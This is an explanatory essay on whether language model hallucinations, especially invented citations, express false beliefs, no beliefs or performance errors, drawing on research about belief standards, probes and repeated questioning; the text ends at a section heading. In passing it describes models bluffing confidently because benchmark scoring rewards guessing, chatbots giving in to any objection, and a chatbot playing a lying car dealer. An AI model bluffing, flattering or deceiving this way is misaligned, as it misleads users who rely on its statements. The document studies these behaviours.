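# Classifying language model hallucinations as false beliefs, non-beliefs or performance errors

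## The falsehoods in question and the three ways to classify them

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also make false statements and cite works that do not exist, in the same assured tone. Researchers call these outputs hallucinations, whatever their cause. The model may have had a mistaken belief, it may have expressed no belief at all, or it may have had the right answer and failed to produce it.

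Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In May 2025, they asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, with no web search. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that Kalai completed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002 with the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The university is right, but the year was 2001 and the real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". Models from DeepSeek and Meta gave two other wrong titles, one attributed to Harvard and the other to MIT.

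If training left GPT-4o with a stored link between Kalai and the boosting title, and the answer reflects that link, then the model has a false belief. If training left nothing about the title, only a lot about Kalai's field and what its dissertation titles usually look like, then the answer is a plausible string of words that expresses no view about the dissertation. If the model's weights do contain the true title, which appears in public bibliographies, but a stronger association with boosting overrode it this time, then the model made a performance error.

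The model's answer is the same under all three classifications, but the remedy differs. If the error is a false belief, an engineer would correct the training data. If the model has no belief on the matter, the engineer would train it to admit ignorance, and if it made a performance error, the engineer would change how the question is asked or the answer is generated. Judging whether the model is honest also requires choosing a classification, because honesty depends on what the speaker believes.

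Invented references are common enough that it matters how we classify them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in four large collections in 2025 alone. They calculated how far untraceable references exceeded the rate before language models came into wide use, then extrapolated from August to the end of the year. A study in *The Lancet*, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a fabricated reference in one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Citations suit this kind of audit because a cited work either exists or does not, but it is harder to establish whether the model "believed" in it.

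### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

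The software can take the most probable token every time, or it can sample, drawing at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting a reply only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A single sampled answer does not show the reader how close the alternatives were in probability.

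The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to give high probability to the text in its training collection. The weights also come to store facts, and this stored information is the model's parametric knowledge, as opposed to information supplied in the prompt. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two further stages that usually follow. Developers train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. They then use human preferences between responses to train a second model, whose scores reward or penalise the original model.

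Pretraining teaches a model to produce likely text, which is not always true. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model well fitted to its data will make errors even if the data contain none. Their result is most precise for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), finds no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that recur in the data, such as references to publications. So scarcity of information is a plausible explanation for a wrong birthday but a weaker one for a wrong reference to a famous article. These results concern error rates over many facts, so they cannot be used to classify any one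 answer.

Later training can make matters worse. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks use this kind of scoring. They compare models tuned for such tests to students who bluff in written exams. If they are right, a confident tone is poor evidence of belief, because the scoring favours it whether or not the model has any basis for its answer.

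### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement that a language model presents as fact and that is false or fabricated. This definition excludes gibberish, which isn't plausible, as well as short stories and openly offered guesses, which aren't presented as fact. In medicine, as Cossio (2025) points out in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, which is not what the word means here.

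The field has not settled on one definition. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) also requires that the statement come without qualifying language, but it counts incoherent and unverified statements as well as false ones. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term back to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. They show that whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends heavily on what it is compared with. Given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a model might reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries could call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on factual questions would call it correct.

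Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into two kinds. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts, as when a model names Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or a supplied text, or contradicts itself. In their example, a summary changes the source of the Nile from the Great Lakes region to "mountain ranges" that don't appear in the document. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this division.

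The classification here applies only to errors about the world. A summary can be unfaithful to its source document but true, or faithful but false, so its faithfulness reveals little about what the model takes the facts to be. One borderline case is a model that searches the web and repeats a falsehood from a page it found. Its answer is faithful to the page but wrong about the world, and the falsehood comes from outside the model's weights.

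A more serious disagreement concerns falsehoods that a model learned. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input. By this definition, a model with training data up to September 2023 that calls the Tokyo games the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but does not hallucinate. The distinction is useful for engineers, because updating a model's information is a different task from training it not to invent answers. But the definition is a bad starting point for asking about belief, because a falsehood learned from the training text is the most natural candidate for a false belief, and many such cases would be excluded before anyone had examined them.

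### The three classifications

Each classification makes a claim about what the model holds true, what it stated, and how the two are connected.

| Classification | What the model holds true | What it stated | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | The false claim | The false claim | The statement expresses the belief |
| Non-belief | Nothing that the answer draws on | The false claim | None: the statement expresses no view on the question |
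| Performance error | The correct claim, or at least the information for it | The false claim | Something in producing the answer kept the correct claim from being expressed |

The middle column is the same in every row, so the output alone cannot show which classification is correct. Each classification applies to a single answer, not to a whole model. The same model may have a false belief about the telephone, have no belief about Kalai's birthday, and make a performance error when giving a title that its weights contain.

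Researchers already sort errors along these lines, but they rarely consider all three options. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, come close to the false-belief classification. They label a wrong answer a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in its correct answers. They use confidence as a stand-in for belief, and the share of wrong answers that count as delusions depends heavily on how confidence is measured. For one set of wrong answers from a small Llama model, it ranged from 20% to 69%. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, provide the basis for the performance-error classification. They separate wrong answers given when the model lacks the relevant knowledge from wrong answers given when it has that knowledge. Lack of knowledge does not establish non-belief, however, since a model that doesn't know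 the correct answer may still believe a wrong one.

Some fabrications are hard to place in the table. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) catalogues invented references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. One credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in virtual environments, with volume and page numbers. The question about Kalai's dissertation has one correct answer that a model might have but fail to produce, whereas a request for a supporting reference has many acceptable answers or none. Calling the Smith and Doe reference a performance error would require saying what correct information the model failed to express, perhaps a real article that would have served or the fact that this one does not exist.

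A belief is, roughly, a state of taking something to be true that guides what its holder says and does. Philosophers disagree over whether this requires a particular kind of internal state or only behaviour that attributing a belief explains well. Charity is the rule that an interpreter should, other things equal, attribute beliefs that are mostly true and coherent. Honesty means saying what one believes and truthfulness means saying what is true, so a statement can be one without being the other. Every hallucination is untruthful, but one that expresses a false belief is still honest. Whether a hallucination is honest is less clear if it is classified as a non-belief or a performance error. Simhi and colleagues call errors made despite knowledge "dishonest", but a slip of the tongue is also an error made despite knowledge, and few people would call it a lie.

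### Competence and performance

The idea of a performance error comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of that language. Ordinary speech is full of false starts and changes of plan. Chomsky attributed these lapses to factors such as limited memory and distraction, and did not conclude that the speakers lacked knowledge of the grammar. Applying the idea of competence to a stored fact about a dissertation needs a defence, because Chomsky used it only for knowledge of a language.

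*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Neither definition assumes a human mind. Good performance and competence can each occur without the other. For example, a student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student who knows the material may fail.

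They describe three ways a language model can fail despite competence. The task may make an irrelevant demand. For example, models often do better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when researchers compare the probabilities of the two sentences than when they ask the model to name the better one. The model may have too little computation available before it must answer. Or one internal process may interfere with another, as when memorised examples disrupt a general method for addition the network has already learned. Interference is the most natural reading of the boosting story about GPT-4o. A model can use extra computation to work out a sum but not an arbitrary title, so if it recovers the title after longer reasoning, without outside help, it probably had the title stored.

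*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that success on one test does not establish a capacity, nor does failure disprove it. Applying this to hallucinations is risky because there is no natural limit on what counts as "ideal conditions". Nearly any model will produce the correct title if the prompt contains most of it. Classifying a hallucination as a performance error therefore requires evidence that the model can give the right answer under conditions that do not supply it.

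### The order of work

The first step is to set the standard for belief, because the spread in Xu and colleagues' figures shows how much a count of beliefs can depend on the measure. The second is to ask again in a fresh conversation, without pressure towards any answer, to see whether the model repeats the false claim. The third is to look for the right answer under other wordings and conditions, because without it there is no performance error to find. Internal signals come after these behavioural checks, which give researchers something to compare them with. Researchers read the signals with probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property such as truth in a model's internal activations. The next step is to consider non-belief on its own evidence, rather than as the default for whatever the other tests leave unexplained. It is reasonable to choose a classification and decide how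 much charity to extend only after these steps. The judgement about honesty comes last, because nobody can tell whether a model said what it believed before settling what, if anything, it believed.

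## Deciding whose belief is at issue and what would count as one

A chatbot's answer comes from a trained network playing a character in a particular conversation. Before testing anything, an assessor has to decide whether the belief in question would be the network's, the character's or the conversation's, and what that candidate would have to do or contain to have one. Either decision can change how the assessor classifies a given falsehood.

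In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe a user who tells a model that someone called Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a list of facts about Lu. The model answers that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Suppose it also states, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, when Lu teaches somewhere else. If the belief has to be the network's and the weights contain nothing about Lu, the statement is a non-belief. But the model may go on to say that Lu has an office in Cambridge, and answer further questions as if Lu worked at Harvard. If a belief can belong to the agent in this one conversation, there is a reasonable case for calling the statement a false belief.

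### The trained network

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan is the best-known critic of using "believes" literally for the network. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he imagines asking a model which country is south of Rwanda and getting the correct answer, Burundi. In his view, the user has really asked which words are likely to follow the question in human writing. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing where Burundi is. A model can also predict that "little" follows "twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know. A network can store knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does, and nobody thinks an encyclopedia has beliefs.

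Shanahan accepts "believes" as shorthand. Saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park does no harm, because nobody takes it literally. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it were a rational agent in order to interpret its behaviour. Shanahan also distinguishes the network from the whole system built around it. It at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but Shanahan thinks a simple question-answering program has none, because it can't check its words against the world. That objection is weaker for a chatbot that can search the web or open a file.

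If an assessor applies Shanahan's standard strictly to the network, every answer is a non-belief, whether correct or hallucinated. The standard may still be right about what belief is, but it can't help anyone decide whether to correct the training data or train the model to admit ignorance.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think the argument's mistake is to infer how a network predicts text from the fact that training rewards it for doing so. They compare training with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and not for truth, yet humans track the truth in some areas because it helps. A network might likewise track truth as a means of predicting text. They treat this as a hypothesis to test and are open to finding that models have no beliefs.

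### The character and the role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a way to keep using everyday words for belief without applying them to the network. Before a conversation starts, the system gives the network hidden text that describes a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. The network then continues the text as that assistant would. On this account, the character can appear to have beliefs even though the network producing it has none.

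The network doesn't settle on one fully defined character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object makes up answers that fit its earlier ones, without picking an object. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, if a chatbot writes that "studies show" something and the user asks which studies, it may give titles that it had not in any sense already chosen.

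Shanahan and colleagues note that people may say something false in good faith because they believe it, say it to deceive, or make it up. In their view, only making things up applies literally to a chatbot, but a chatbot can play a character who does any of the three. Their example of good-faith error is a network whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. It outputs that France are the champions, because a well-informed person in 2018 would have said so.

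They also propose a way to tell the cases apart by generating the answer many times:

- If the chatbot is making things up, its answers will differ widely in meaning.
- If it is playing an honest character with wrong information in its weights, the answers will barely differ.
- If it is playing a deceiver, the answers may also be steady, but they should change with what the listener knows. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. An investigator could expose the lie by playing both buyers.

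By this test, DeepSeek-V3 was making things up when it gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Making things up corresponds closely to the non-belief classification, and good-faith error to the false-belief classification, as long as the assessor is willing to speak of the character's beliefs. But the scheme has no category for performance errors. Suppose a network's weights contain the real title of Kalai's dissertation, but stronger associations often lead it to give a wrong one. Repeated sampling might then produce the real title along with several wrong ones, and the model would appear to be making things up. An assessor who uses this test therefore has to check whether any of the answers is correct, as well as measure how much they vary.

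Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, which have only been pretrained. They say it is unclear how later training affects the role-play account, and almost every chatbot the public uses has had that training.

Researchers also disagree about whether a character can have beliefs. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that characters are projections in the user's mind, partly because several models may each produce some of one character's replies in a single conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against Birch that characters could plausibly have minds, with beliefs and desires that persist. If Birch is right, calling an answer the character's good-faith error only describes how the answer looks to a reader.

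### The agent that exists for one conversation

The philosopher David Chalmers prefers a third candidate. In the abstract of a talk on *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he identifies the thing users talk to as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. The software engineer Ben Congdon summarises the reasoning in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025). The weights are only numbers and compute nothing until hardware runs them. The hardware serves many users at once, and a conversation can move from one machine to another without anyone noticing. The conversation history links the replies, because it passes to whichever machine produces the next one.

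Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much it matters whether a belief is attributed to the network or to a single conversation. They gave two models cases that required judgement, such as whether a player in a game of hidden roles was the werewolf. A model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning for each case, and the researchers asked it for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Answers that followed one piece also helped predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. Instances of the same network therefore shared much of their outlook, but reasoning in one conversation could lead an instance to a different view.

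These were judgements under uncertainty, not recalled facts. Reasoning may matter much less when a model gives the capital of France, and perhaps more when it justifies a reference it has just invented. Congdon has a different worry about conversation-level beliefs. A single instruction to play a villain can reverse them, so Congdon doubts that they are psychological states rather than predictions that depend on context.

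The best choice depends on what the assessor wants to know. An engineer deciding whether to change the training data needs to know about the network, or the network in its usual assistant role. Neutral questioning in a fresh conversation suits that purpose because it removes the earlier conversation's influence. A user deciding whether to trust the rest of a conversation has more reason to ask about the agent in that conversation. If a model cites an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe", defends it for ten replies and then gives a different reference in a fresh conversation, the assessor might find a false belief in the first conversation and none in the network. These findings are compatible, but a report that states only that "the model believed it" will mislead some readers about whose belief it was.

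### Belief as a good explanation of behaviour

The assessor then needs a standard for what counts as a belief. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances they cover, and how easy they are to work out. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is a poor explanation, because nobody can specify independently when the apple "wants" to fall. Saying that someone bought a cup of coffee because they wanted one is a much better explanation. It predicts that they will stop after several cups and may want another tomorrow, and nobody has to model their brain cells to work this out.

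In the example of Lu, the belief about Harvard is worth attributing to the model because it predicts that the model will place the office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald add that if the model's further answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, the attribution would eventually predict too little to be worth making. If the model were that inconsistent about everything, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

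Interpretationism is also compatible with the other two classifications. Lederman and Mahowald point out that beliefs and desires don't explain everything people do. People have beliefs, but their speech errors and invented memories need a different kind of explanation. A language model could likewise have many beliefs and still produce a reference that expresses none of them.

Smolin and Wilder turned the interpretationist idea into a measurement. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the werewolf game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions about one unknown fact. Some questions asked how likely the fact was, and others asked for a decision that depended on it, such as whether to accept a bet. They then tested whether one number per case, a degree of belief z between 0 and 1, could account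 for all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions, their formula was:

logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

The values of a and b depend on the question, but z is the same for every question about a case. Because b has to be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction matters because a flexible enough formula could fit almost any behaviour, and we would then have no reason to call z a belief.

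The researchers inferred z from a model's answers to some questions and used it to predict its other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, the probability a model stated when asked had over 90% of the predictive power of z inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models were harder to predict and often answered differently when the researchers presented the same decision as a bet.

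This is good evidence that the vocabulary of belief is useful for capable models. It is weaker evidence about hallucinations, because the model was given relevant information and every question concerned an unknown with two possible values, whereas a request for a reference has countless possible answers. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

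### Dispositions, experience and internal states

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a related view, superficialism, which makes belief depend on what a being does and would do, what it consciously experiences, and passing mental states that themselves come down to behaviour and experience. On this view, the deep structure of the brain or program doesn't matter. To apply it to the Smith and Doe reference, an assessor would ask what the model would do in many situations, such as whether it would put the article in a bibliography, recommend it to a student, or object if a user said that no such article existed. If the model would do these things reliably, its behaviour would support attributing a false belief to it, even if nobody understood its internal workings.

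Belief may require conscious experience as well as certain behaviour. A person who believes that an article exists is surprised when the library has no record of it, and surprise is partly a feeling. Schwitzgebel thinks that if belief depends on behaviour alone, language models may soon have beliefs and perhaps already do. But if belief also requires consciousness, we can't determine whether a model has beliefs by asking it more questions.

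Representationalists place belief inside the system. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a belief, on this view, as a state that carries information, has content that can be true or false, can cause things to happen, and plays a particular role in the system. For the Smith and Doe reference to express a belief, the network would need a state that represents the article as existing and helps produce the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this approach but also require stable dispositions to act.

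Interpretationists and representationalists can disagree about whether a model has a belief even when they have all the evidence. A model might consistently say that an invented article is real because it is good at continuing a text in which the article has already appeared. An interpretationist can say the model believes the article is real if attributing that belief predicts its replies well. A representationalist would ask whether the network represents the article as real or only represents that the conversation so far treats it as real.

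Friedman and Duede raise a similar difficulty for representationalists. People sometimes accept a claim, treating it as good enough to act on, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with the practical stakes. Both states can guide behaviour and fit together coherently, so Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can distinguish them. A model completing a bibliography might accept a reference without believing it, because the task calls for one. To find out whether it believes the reference or only accepts it, Friedman and Duede would vary the evidence and the stakes and observe the model's behaviour.

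### Quasi-belief

Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to discuss a model's apparent beliefs without first settling this argument. In the passage Congdon quotes, Chalmers says that a model quasi-believes a claim if an appropriate way of interpreting its behaviour would credit it with believing that claim. An interpretationist would call this belief, but Chalmers takes no position on whether a quasi-belief is a real belief.

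The term "quasi-belief" leaves open whether suitable behaviour is enough for belief and whether a language model has any mental states. All three classifications still apply, since a model can have a false quasi-belief about a dissertation's title, have no quasi-belief about it, or quasi-believe the right title and fail to give it.

But the assessor still has to decide whether the quasi-belief belongs to the network, the character or the agent in the conversation, and whether the model's behaviour supports a quasi-belief in this particular falsehood. The definition refers to an "appropriate" way of interpreting behaviour, and people can disagree about what is appropriate. The term "quasi-belief" also leaves open whether a system with only quasi-beliefs can lie.

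Chalmers admits that a system needs very little to have quasi-beliefs, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of a flat. Congdon thinks that this makes the concept too weak, and that philosophers will eventually have to say whether models have real beliefs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper about assessing consciousness in AI, also points out that developers train language models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation, so imitation is a rival explanation for anything human-like in their behaviour. This applies especially to invented references. A model imitating academic writing would produce authors' names, a volume number and page numbers, so the detail in the Smith and Doe reference is not evidence that the model believed the article existed.

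### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein give the most detailed standard for an internal state. They recommend looking inside models because models' behaviour is limited and researchers can inspect every number in the network. For example, researchers can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering money for a correct bet, but a model cannot collect its winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that a representation should meet to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

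**Accuracy.** The answers researchers read from the representation should be mostly correct on questions where they expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. For references, an assessor would first check that the representation separates famous articles from obvious fakes. This step doesn't use the Smith and Doe reference.

The representation should be **coherent** across logically related sentences. It should treat "Smith and Doe wrote this article" and "This article is by Smith and Doe" alike, and "Smith and Doe did not write this article" as their opposite. It should also work for combinations of sentences, such as a claim that the article exists and appeared in a given year. Existing methods have had trouble with this. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, one method's accuracy fell from over 80% to between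 40% and 60%.

**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the representation should work across subjects. If a probe works for cities and numbers but not for publications, its reading of the Smith and Doe reference is weak evidence of what the model believes about it. Herrmann and Levinstein include this requirement partly for practical reasons. A model might track truth differently in each subject, but researchers would then struggle to find its beliefs.

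**Use.** The model should use the representation in producing its output. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes. In one of their illustrations, a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation. For the invented reference, they could push the representation towards false and check whether the model withdraws the citation or warns that the article may not exist. If the model still cites the article exactly as before, the representation probably played no part in the answer.

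### How a false belief can meet an accuracy requirement

Herrmann and Levinstein apply their accuracy requirement to a chosen set of questions rather than to each belief, so it allows for false beliefs. If each belief had to be true, every hallucination would have to be a non-belief or a performance error. A representation that is right about almost every famous article can be wrong about an obscure one, and they say explicitly that a representation of truth can give a claim the wrong value.

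But the requirement is hard to test in the cases that matter here, because researchers can check accuracy only where they know the answer and expect the model to know it too. Models often invent references where they have little information, so researchers have to establish that a method works on well-known facts and then trust it on obscure ones.

That trust is also most likely to fail in cases like an invented reference. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that other properties, such as being easy to verify online, can coincide with truth in a test set. For references, one such property is looking like a normal reference. A probe that has learned to detect this property instead of truth will do well on famous articles and clumsy fakes, but it will also mark a plausible invented article as true. The assessor will then seem to have found a false belief, although the probe has detected only the reference's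 format.

The assessor can reduce this risk by testing the probe on real references that look odd and on invented ones that look normal. It also helps to test common misconceptions, because they probably appeared often in the model's training data and the model may well believe some of them. Herrmann and Levinstein considered replacing accuracy with reasonableness, so that a representation could qualify as a belief if its errors were sensible given the training data. That would suit learned falsehoods better, but they rejected it because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. They see detecting systematically false beliefs as a later step, once researchers can reliably identify true ones.

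Before looking at the results, an assessor should therefore record whose belief is at issue and which standard applies. Otherwise, the assessor can too easily pick the standard that gives the expected answer. The table lists the evidence allowed under each standard and what an assessor would need to show to attribute an invented reference to a false belief.

| Standard | Evidence it admits | What would support a false belief in an invented reference |
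|---|---|---|
| Shanahan's strict use of "believes", applied to the network | None from the network's text alone | Nothing |
| Role-play account | Variation across repeated answers and across listeners | The character gives the same reference each time, whoever is asking; the network itself has no belief |
| Interpretationism | Any behaviour that the belief would predict, compared with rival explanations | Later answers fit the article's existence, and no other explanation does as well |
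| Superficialism | Actual and potential behaviour, and conscious experience if there is any | The model would rely on, recommend and defend the article in many situations |
| Quasi-belief | The same behaviour as interpretationism | The same pattern of answers, with no claim that the belief is genuine |
| Representationalism | Internal states and their effects on the output | A state represents the article as real and helps to produce the answer |
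| Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements | Readings of a representation on known facts, reworded sentences and different subjects, and the effects of changing it | A representation that meets all four requirements marks the article as real, and changing it changes the answer |

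## Asking again: whether the false statement holds steady

One false answer can't establish a false belief under most of these standards, because a belief should also affect what a model says and does elsewhere. An assessor can look for those effects without access to the model's internals by asking again. Suppose a model has cited the nonexistent article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe". The table lists five checks, from simplest to most demanding.

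| Check | Result that favours a false belief | Result that counts against one |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request in fresh conversations | The model gives the same article each time | It gives a different article each time |
| Reword the request | The article stays the same | The article changes with the wording |
| Ask for consequences, such as what the article found | The details agree across conversations | The model makes up new details each time |
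| Challenge the answer by saying that no library has the article | The model defends the article and its reasons fit together | It withdraws the article at once |
| Set a task that depends on the article, such as compiling a reading list | The model includes the article without a reminder | It leaves the article out or warns that it may not exist |

The assessor should run the same checks on a fact that the model certainly knows. Some chatbots give in to almost any objection, so a model that withdraws its claim that the Smith and Doe article exists may do the same for a famous real article just as quickly. In that case, the challenge has measured how agreeable the model is and provides little evidence about what it believes.

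Even if a model fails these checks, the correct answer may be among the varying ones, which would suggest a performance error.

### Questioning models about their own references

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) borrowed a technique from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask them open questions. They asked six models for five existing titles on each of 200 computer science topics, for 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact title found nothing. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other five models invented between 59.6% and 76.7%.

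The researchers then questioned each model about the titles it had generated. For the direct question, they asked whether the title existed, using three wordings and sampling ten answers to each, and recorded how often the model answered yes. For the indirect question, they asked in three separate sessions who wrote the work, then had the same model estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. In their illustration, a model answers that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists, but lists Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as its authors in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

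Both kinds of question helped separate real titles from invented ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random real title above a random invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. GPT-4's AUC was 0.878 with the indirect question and 0.887 with the plainest direct one. The indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two kinds worked best for every model.

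These results count against false belief for most of the invented titles, since a model that believed a particular book existed would usually have a settled view of who wrote it. One exception was "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", a title GPT-4 invented and attributed to Hillier and Lieberman in all three sessions. Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real book called "Introduction to Operations Research". The answers were steady because the invented title resembled the real one, so GPT-4 may have had only a true belief about the real book. The test can also miss a real belief, since a model may recognise a real title without being able to name its authors.

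### Invented references in current models

Newer models still invent references when they answer from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. The models invented a reference in 55.4% of responses, and the five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were invented.

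Many of the other references were partly right. Topaz and colleagues examined those that named a real article and included a working identifier for it. The journal was correct in 97.1% of these and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. Typically, the model gave the right first author and invented the rest. An assessor may therefore have to classify the parts of a reference separately. The model probably has stored information about the title and journal, while the co-authors may be plausible names that don't reflect any belief about who wrote the article.

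Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten models the same requests three times. Citations that a model gave in at least two of the three runs matched a real work 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared only once. Naser concludes that models retrieve real citations from something stable but make up false ones afresh each time.

Naser's matching rule was strict, however. It put the models' hallucination rates between 11.4% and 56.8%, while a looser rule put them between 9.3% and 23.8%. Naser checked 75 of the citations that only the looser rule accepted, and 71 were real. Some of the citations that appeared once were therefore probably real works with garbled details. The gap between repeated and unrepeated citations is still large, and Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar one in *GhostCite*. They tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science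 and found hallucination rates from 14% to 95%. They also measured how stable citations were across runs. Depending on the model, real citations averaged up to 0.58 on this measure and invented ones up to 0.23.

Models answered direct questions poorly in the same study. The researchers gave each model 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers and asked whether each was valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The most accurate model reached 56%, but only because it rejected nearly every reference, including 44 of the 50 valid ones. This doesn't contradict the finding about GPT-4, because Agrawal and colleagues asked models about titles the models themselves had produced. But it means an assessor shouldn't treat "yes, that article exists" as evidence of a belief without checking how often the model answers yes about other references.

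Web search changes what these tests measure. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references from mid-2025 AI tools. Only 3% were fabricated, none of them by ChatGPT Deep Research, which used search and checking the most. Testing what a model's weights contain requires turning search off, because the model may otherwise repeat an answer only because search keeps returning the same result.

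A model could also learn a false reference from papers that contain it. Topaz and colleagues looked for signs of this using fifty of their passages that had each been published with a known invented reference. The models rarely reproduced any part of that reference, and when they invented one, it was generally different. Most invented references probably appear in too few papers for a model to learn them.

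A few false citations are much more common. Xu, Qiu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that gave the same wrong title for a real paper on a method called AugMix, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations of that title. A model trained on enough of those papers could plausibly learn the wrong title and give it every time. If it also used that title in a bibliography and defended it when challenged, there would be a good case for calling the error a false belief. The case is much weaker for the Smith and Doe article, because there is no sign that a model could have learned it.

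### Why a second answer in the same conversation proves little

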